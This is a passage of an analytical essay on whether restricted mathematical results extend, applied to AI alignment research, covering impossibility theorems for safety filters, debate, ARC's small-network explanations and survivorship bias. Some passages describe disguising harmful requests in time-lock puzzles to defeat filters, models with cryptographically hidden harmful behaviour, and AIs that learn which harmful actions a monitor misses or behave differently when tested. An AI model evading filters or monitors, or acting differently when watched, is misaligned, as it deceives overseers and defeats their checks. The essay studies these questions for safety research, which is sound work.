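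The second proof assumes that agents can learn about an objective only from samples and individual scores, just as the programs in the construction of oracle B could learn about B only through queries. The bound does not apply to methods that can use the structure of the problem. ARC's estimates for random networks, which beat sampling by the widest margin on rare events, are a small example. Nayebi recommends keeping the list of objectives short and concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations. A follow-up paper proposes such a list for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown.

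### Filters weaker than the model

Many companies use a smaller program to block harmful requests before they reach a language model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no request filter can work if it runs much faster than the model and cannot examine the model's internals. Ball and colleagues think it is realistic to assume the filter is weaker than the model, because anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place.

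One impossibility result about filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to open. The model has enough time to open a puzzle and the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell a harmful request inside a puzzle from an innocent one. If the model shares a secret with the user, a weaker assumption is enough, and the theorem covers every polynomial-time filter.

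Of these results, Ball and colleagues' is the most like the natural proofs barrier. Razborov and Rudich showed that a certain kind of test cannot tell pseudorandom functions from random ones, and Ball and colleagues show that filters cannot tell disguised requests from ordinary ones. Both results describe exactly which methods they rule out, and both depend on a cryptographic assumption. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but point out that cryptographic flaws that once looked artificial later led to real thefts.

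The theorem does not rule out filters that examine the model's internals or have as much computing time as the model, or training the model itself to refuse a request once it has understood it. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence, but the theorem supports this only for filters outside the model.

Their theorem about answers is stronger in one way, because it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. But it assumes a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult, and they choose that measure in the proof to suit the model. They agree that a filter on answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

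*Position*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, also addresses a single method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It states that no system trained this way can represent diverse human values, use only polynomial resources and resist manipulation all at once. This claim does not rule out other training methods, or systems that give up one of the three aims.

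### Adversaria and Basinland

Whether worst-case theorems matter depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two extreme possibilities in a talk written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so safety methods must hold in the worst case and a single flaw can be fatal. In "Basinland", alignment is hard but there is no adversary. A system that starts close enough to good behaviour gets pulled further towards it, and several partial solutions can add up to a full one. Irving says we don't know which world we are in, and that the way we train and use AI may decide it.

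Irving borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds for complexity theory. In one of them, Heuristica, P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average, so a worst-case lower bound can be true even though typical cases are easy. Rice's theorem and the coNP result hold in both Adversaria and Basinland, so they are not evidence about which we live in, though they matter more in Adversaria, where an AI may steer towards the worst case. Nayebi's main bound assumes no adversary, so it could apply even in Basinland, but it is small for a few thousand objectives. A lower bound for systems produced by ordinary training would be much better evidence, and none of these papers proves one. Irving thinks such evidence would be valuable even if it were bad news, because it would affect policy and decisions about using AI.

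### What a counterpart of relativization would need

Baker, Gill and Solovay ruled out a class of proofs by building a setting where every step of such a proof works but its conclusion is false. A counterpart for alignment would need to define exactly a class of safety arguments and present an unsafe system on which every argument in the class succeeds.

The unsafe system could be as artificial as oracle A. An argument that claims to cover every model must also cover contrived ones, so the theorem about filters can use a contrived model. But most safety arguments are about one particular model and can use facts about it, such as how its developers trained it. The definition of the class would therefore have to specify which facts an argument may use.

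Suppose an argument may use only the model's answers to a fixed, finite list of tests. Yao proves that some policy passes all the tests but is catastrophic on another input. Baker and colleagues used the same idea when they added to the oracle B a string that a program had not queried. Yao's result meets both requirements, but this class of arguments is too weak to be of much interest, since few people would rely on fixed tests alone.

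Yao also attempts a more ambitious theorem about alignment methods that preserve a model's capabilities. The unsafe system is a model whose harmful behaviour depends on the secret key of a pseudorandom function, so nobody can find that behaviour without breaking the cryptography. The weakness is in how the theorem describes the class of methods. Removing the hidden behaviour changes what the model can do, and the theorem doesn't make clear whether a method that removes it still counts as preserving the model's capabilities.

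ARC's vault example suggests a better class of arguments, those that conclude a reporter is truthful because it gives the right answer whenever people know the answer. A reporter that imitates what people believe would also give those answers, but it would mislead people when their beliefs are wrong. To turn this into a theorem, someone would have to construct a truthful reporter and an imitating one for a specific predictor, and say exactly which training methods use only the answers people know.

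Relativization applies to one alignment proposal. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training AIs by debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge resembles the verifier in an interactive proof, but Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE does not let one AI replace the two debaters, because human judgement acts as an oracle in this setting and the theorem does not relativize. Its proof uses arithmetization, which requires answers at points like x = 5 that don't correspond to any actual case a person could judge. Two debaters avoid the problem because their method works with any oracle. To settle a claim of the form "for every x there is a y", one picks x, the other picks y, and the judge answers a single question about the result.

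It also assumes that the debaters play perfectly. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, plausible, false argument whose flaw neither side could find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each seems 99.9% likely to be right. The chance that all are right is about 37%, but an honest debater cannot tell which step is wrong. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, still has no good solution and can defeat any method in which AIs help people supervise stronger AIs.

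This is an obstruction, like the quadratic sets on which Roth's method fails. Irving wants to prove which supervision methods fail and which still work when a given obstacle is present. Such theorems could be barriers for alignment, each covering a precisely defined family of methods. They would be harder to prove for what AI companies do now, which Irving describes as a mixture of training a model's character, using models to supervise one another and watching for bad behaviour. Nobody has described that mixture precisely enough for a theorem to cover it.

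## Tests for whether a restricted result will extend

Nobody has proved a barrier theorem for the methods that AI companies use, so people choosing which alignment problems to work on have to rely on weaker signs of whether a restricted result will extend or stall. The mathematical cases suggest five questions that someone could have asked before the outcome was known, though some of them turn out to be poor guides.

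### Five questions

One test is whether the target problem reduces to the special case. By 1986, mathematicians had shown that the semistable case of modularity implied Fermat's Last Theorem, so Wiles knew that proving this case would be enough.

One test is to find where the proof uses the restriction and what fails at the smallest step beyond it. A result passes if the restriction matters in one identifiable step and the rest of the proof survives. Half of Roth's argument for three-term progressions still worked for four terms, and the quadratic sets showed what the other half lacked. The proof that two-dimensional fluids stay smooth fails entirely in three dimensions, because all of it depends on each parcel keeping its vorticity.

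One test is whether the same argument would prove something false in a nearby setting. The Epstein zeta function, Tao's averaged fluid equation and Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracle A are settings of this kind. Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, written after Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P ≠ NP in 2010, lists a check of this type first. Anyone claiming a proof should be able to explain at once why it fails for 2SAT, or for puzzles with conditions like "an odd number of x, y and z are true". A computer solves the odd-number puzzles quickly by eliminating variables, as in ordinary linear equations. Aaronson was fairly sure that this check had refuted every attempt he had seen.

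Norbert Blum's 2017 attempt to prove P ≠ NP shows how easily an expert can overlook a false statement that his argument would also prove. Blum claimed that a method for proving lower bounds on circuits without NOT gates gives the same bounds when NOT gates are allowed. If so, Tardos's function would need exponential-size circuits even with NOT gates, but it has polynomial-size ones. According to *P&lt;NP* (2020), this function was the counterexample that refuted the paper, which Blum retracted. Aaronson, in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, noted that the paper was clearly written and had passed many of the most obvious checks.

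Has anyone weakened the restriction by degrees? For the Euler equations, mathematicians made the outside force smoother and smoother before they removed it.

One test is whether any full solution must also settle the restricted case. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent, for example, has to cover the exponent 37. Aaronson uses the same reasoning to judge claimed proofs that P ≠ NP. Such a proof should also yield the known lower bounds for restricted circuits, so a paper that proves nothing weaker along the way is suspect.

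Experts can disagree about which problem has to be solved first. Valiant argued that complexity theorists should settle the algebraic version of P versus NP before the ordinary one. A circuit that works for every number system also works for 0s and 1s, so there are fewer such circuits to rule out, and failing even there was a bad sign. Sipser (1992), in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*, agreed that the field lacked problems of intermediate difficulty. But he denied that the algebraic version was a prerequisite, because a harder problem can be clearer. The algebraic version was settled first, in November 2026, and P versus NP is still open.

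### The cases as they stood

The table gives the answers for each case in the year shown. "Yes" is a forecast that the result or its method will help solve the general problem, "no" is a forecast that it will not, and ✗ marks a wrong forecast. A dash means the question had no clear answer at the time.

| Case and year | Reduction | One step breaks | No known false neighbour | Weakened by degrees | Needed anyway | Did it extend? |
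|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kummer's method for Fermat, 1980 | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
| Semistable modularity, for Fermat, 1986 | yes | – | – | – | no ✗ | yes |
| Semistable modularity, for all elliptic curves, 1999 | no ✗ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Roth's method, for longer progressions, 1977 | no ✗ | yes | no ✗ | no ✗ | yes | yes |
| Curves over finite fields, for the Riemann hypothesis, 1970 | no ✗ | no ✗ | – | no ✗ | no ✗ | yes |
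| Checked zeros, 2021 | no | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
| Two thirds of the zeros, August 2026 | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | no | – | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
| Smooth fluids in two dimensions, for three, 2014 | no | no | no | no | yes ✗ | no |
| Layered Euler blow-up with a force, September 2026 | no ✗ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes vortex with a force, September 2026 | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
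| Proved cases of the Hirsch conjecture, 2009 | no | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
| Fast algorithms for special linear programs, 2024 | no | no | no | yes | yes | not yet clear |
| Diagonalization, for P versus NP, 1975 | no | yes ✗ | no | no | yes ✗ | no |
| Circuits without NOT gates, for P versus NP, 1985 | no | no | no | no | yes ✗ | no |
| Constant-depth circuits, for P versus NP, 1987 | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | yes ✗ | no |
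| Wrong forecasts | 4 of 15 | 4 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 9 of 14 | 12 of 15 | |

Some of these entries are debatable, and anyone who fills in such a table once the outcomes are known will be tempted to make the signs fit them. "No" in the last column sometimes means only "not so far". The count leaves out linear programming because it is still unclear whether OpenAI's algorithm uses the earlier methods. The entry for curves depends on Alpöge's recollection of how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began.

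Only five of the 15 cases extended, so always predicting that a result wouldn't extend would have led to five mistakes. Asking about a reduction leads to slightly fewer, as does asking about what breaks. The other three questions lead to more, although one of them gives useful warnings.

The method failed in five of the six cases where people knew of a false neighbour. The exception is Roth's method, which Gowers rescued by changing exactly the part that could not detect the quadratic sets. Not knowing of a false neighbour is only weak evidence that a method will extend, because it may only mean that nobody has looked. In September 2026, the answers to all five questions were the same for the two fluid constructions with a force. Constantin and colleagues distinguished the two by looking for a reason why the force could not be removed from OpenAI's vortex and proving a theorem that gave one.

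Asking whether the restriction can be weakened by degrees gave nine yeses, and only two were right. In five of the seven failures, no amount of further progress of the same kind would have reached the goal. Mathematicians could have kept checking zeros, or settling irregular primes one at a time, and still have had infinitely many left. But a force can be reduced all the way to zero. If we count a yes only where the sequence of improvements could reach the general problem, the test gives four wrong answers instead of nine. This refinement is based on the same cases, though, so it would need new ones to confirm it.

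Any full solution must settle every special case and every weaker conclusion, since the general statement implies them. Asking whether a full solution must settle a result therefore gives almost no information about whether the method behind that result will extend. The answer was no in only two cases, semistable modularity as a route to Fermat and the theorem about curves, and both results helped.

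Analogues are the hardest to judge, because the same analogy can help with one problem and not another. Sipser describes one in which "countable" corresponds to "polynomial". He first proved that no circuit of countable size and fixed depth computes a parity function of infinitely many variables, which guided his proof with Furst and Saxe for ordinary circuits. The analogy also matches NP with certain sets of real numbers, the analytic sets. A classical theorem shows that some analytic set has a complement that is not analytic, which corresponds to NP ≠ coNP. Sipser found a new proof of that theorem that avoids diagonalization and hoped it might help in the finite case, but nobody has turned it into a proof that NP ≠ coNP.

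### The optimism of the mid-1980s

Fortnow recalled in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (2009) that when he started graduate school in the mid-1980s, many people expected circuit complexity to settle P versus NP soon. They had just seen strong bounds for parity, then for clique, then for circuits with counting gates. *Circuit complexity and p versus np* (2005) includes the line "We could taste P≠NP." After the 1987 papers, the great results stopped coming.

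By 1985, people could have been more cautious about extending results from circuits without NOT gates to all circuits. Sipser points out that Razborov's method also gave a superpolynomial lower bound for perfect matching, the problem of pairing up everyone in a group so that each pair is compatible. Jack Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for matching in 1965, so that bound could not hold for all circuits. Three years after Razborov's result, Tardos showed that the gap between circuits with and without NOT gates can be exponential.

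Constant-depth circuits were harder to judge. Three of the five answers in 1987 were yes, and nobody described a general reason for the method to stall until Razborov and Rudich in 1994. But the proof had already failed at the smallest step, from a prime such as 3 to the number 6, and nobody could say how to repair it. In 1992 Sipser reported that many researchers still considered circuits the most viable route. He listed Razborov's approximation method among the promising directions, although Razborov had shown that one version was too weak and that a stronger version was much harder to use.

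The rapid pace of results was evidence only about restricted circuits, because each new theorem still relied on a restriction that general circuits lack.

### The cases nobody remembers

All the cases in the table belong to famous problems, and we remember most restricted results because somebody later built on them. Most attempts that led nowhere left no record, so looking only at Wiles and Weil makes special cases seem to work remarkably often.

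The table illustrates how large the distortion may be. Exactly one step broke in three of the four cases that extended and for which the question had an answer, and in three of the nine that did not extend. A case in the table with this sign therefore had about an even chance of extending. Suppose that in reality only 20 of every 1,000 restricted results extend, and that the sign is as common in each group as it is in the table. Then 15 of the 20 successes have the sign, but so do about 327 of the 980 failures. The sign still roughly doubles the chance that a result will extend, but only from 2% to about 4%.

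Success stories also tend to include restricted results that were useful later but did not solve the general problem. Kummer's ideals changed number theory but did not by themselves prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent. The bounds for constant-depth circuits led to learning algorithms and pseudorandom bits but did not prove that P ≠ NP.

### What changes when the problem is alignment

Most of the five questions require an exact statement of the general problem. Without one, nobody can prove that the problem reduces to a smaller one, or that every solution must also solve the smaller one. *Alignment* means different things to different researchers, and even its parts are hard to measure. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) lists some of the reasons: the worst case may be what matters, many people and AI systems may interact, and behaviour such as cheating is not always easy to define.

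Most evidence about alignment is also experimental. A reader of Kummer's proof can find the step that assumes p does not divide the class number. But if a training method makes a small model honest, the experiment does not show which feature of the small model the result depended on. Researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as size or the kind of task, but they may not think of the one that matters.

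Unlike numbers, AI models change, so a result about this year's models may not hold for next year's. A capable model may also notice that people are testing it and behave differently. This makes the false-neighbour question harder and more important, because the neighbour to worry about is a model that passes every test but would misbehave outside them.

A restricted result may also extend too late to be useful. It took 45 years to repair Roth's method, and Fermat's Last Theorem was proved about 145 years after Kummer's work. People who worry about advanced AI often think in years, not decades, so a partial result that takes half a century to lead to a general solution may be worthless to them.

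Restricted results are in one way more attractive in alignment than in mathematics. A monitor that catches two thirds of an AI's harmful actions prevents a good deal of harm, whereas a proof that two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved. But if the AI learns which harmful actions the monitor misses, the monitor may be worth very little, and it may encourage people to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

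### Direct attacks and productive mistakes

In an online discussion about what a university course on AI safety should cover, one participant proposed the hard part of alignment, which is giving a model the values you want and being certain it has them. Another agreed that this deserved emphasis but compared it with P versus NP. Complexity theorists would like to solve that problem, but few say they are working on it, because they have proofs that whole classes of direct approaches fail. Instead they study something related that they expect to have to settle first, such as algebraic complexity. The second participant thought that alignment researchers had likewise tried to write down a solution, failed, and turned to problems that might help them with the hard part.

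One respondent agreed in general and guessed that alignment would prove easier than P versus NP, but allowed that this might be ignorance. The respondent also complained that there was still no clear account of what the hard part is, let alone how to work on it. Someone else suggested teaching barriers to alignment, though less exact ones than those in mathematics. For example, a plan fails if it depends on first observing how a fully superhuman AI behaves, because there may be no second attempt.

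The comparison accurately describes how researchers behave, but it gives alignment researchers a weaker excuse for working indirectly. People have tried and failed to write down a solution to alignment, but nobody has proved that such attempts must fail. Complexity theorists were in the same position before 1975. Algebraic complexity, the commenter's own example, also shows that indirect work can succeed completely and still leave the direct question open.

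Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, defends indirect work more strongly. He would not bet on any current alignment proposal, yet thinks the field is making progress, because research usually advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. His title comes from Shimura's memoir of Taniyama, whose conjecture led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimura wrote that Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction", and that he had tried to imitate this and found it hard. Shimi disagrees with how ARC stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and with every solution so far, but he values the project because it pushes people either to solve the problem or to explain why it cannot be solved. He wants many different approaches, since no single researcher is good at finding every kind of evidence.

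One commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* raised the problem of survivorship bias, since many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many bad ones. The commenter thought it would be useful to know whether the great ideas had anything recognisable in common at the time, and added that history is full of odd ideas that solved some important problem, but alignment researchers need ideas that solve alignment. Another commenter thought that a community that assumes its problem is solvable should have at least a few members trying to prove that it isn't, as Gödel did with Hilbert's programme.

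People who want work aimed at the hard part, such as Soares, need not object to mistakes. Another researcher, who had asked for more compelling insights, wrote in a related exchange that he liked productive mistakes. He complained that outsiders often can't tell whether someone is claiming a path to a full solution or just pursuing the best lead available. Making this clear would settle part of the dispute, because we only need to learn something from a lead if it fails.

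Judging by the cases, a mistake is productive when it produces an exact example that the next attempt must handle. The quadratic sets were such an example for Roth's method, and Tardos's function was one for circuits without NOT gates. Taniyama could make mistakes in the right direction because number theorists could calculate with elliptic curves and see where a guess went wrong. Shimi's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of alignment where a failed idea produces something others can check, and weakest where researchers can disagree about whether an idea failed.

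### The tests on very small networks

ARC's work on very small networks is a good test case because ARC has an exact standard for an explanation. The explanation must predict a network's accuracy at least as well as test runs that use the same amount of compute. The general problem is to meet this standard for large trained networks, including for failures too rare for tests to find.

There is no reduction. Nobody has shown that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters would be enough to explain one with a trillion.

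The restriction to small networks matters throughout the analysis. ARC explained the 10-parameter network by going through six regions of inputs, each corresponding to a pattern of which neurons are active at each step. Two neurons and two steps allow at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Far fewer may occur in practice, but still too many to go through by hand.

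For the false-neighbour question, we can ask whether the same explanation would also predict good performance from a network that works badly. ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network passes this test. If the network's nearly equal weights agreed only to one part in 100, instead of one in 2,048, ARC's calculation would give an error on about one input in 630, instead of one in 13,000. The partial account of the 432-parameter network does not pass, because it also fits the network that ARC built by hand and so does not explain why that network is right 99% of the time and the trained one only 95.3%.

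ARC has gradually relaxed the restriction, from networks with 10 parameters to ones with 32, but is stuck at 432. Analyzing networks one at a time by hand would never cover all of them.

Whether a full solution must settle this case depends on the goal. A general method for explaining networks has to work on the 432-parameter network. But alignment may not need such a method, since people might make AI systems safe through training and supervision without explaining them in ARC's sense.

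By these tests, analysing small networks by hand looks like proving Fermat's Last Theorem one exponent at a time, and it is unlikely to extend. ARC's estimates for wide random networks do better on the question of what breaks, because they rely on one identifiable assumption, that the neurons are nearly independent apart from a few corrections. Training breaks that assumption, much as Roth's estimate fails for four-term progressions, but the rest of the method might still work with a better way of tracking the dependence between neurons.

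The verdict on small networks would change if an automatic method matched sampling on the 432-parameter network and then, without any adjustment, on the largest in the collection, which has 1,408 parameters. Success on the second network would matter more because it would show that the method does not depend on facts about one network. The verdict on random networks would change if an estimate kept outperforming sampling while a network learned a real task instead of copying another random network.

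A negative result could be just as decisive. ARC is betting that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. Someone could show this is false by finding a small network that ordinary training produces quickly and proving that any explanation of it takes vastly longer to find. A network with a cryptographic key hidden in it by hand would not be enough, because training did not find the key.
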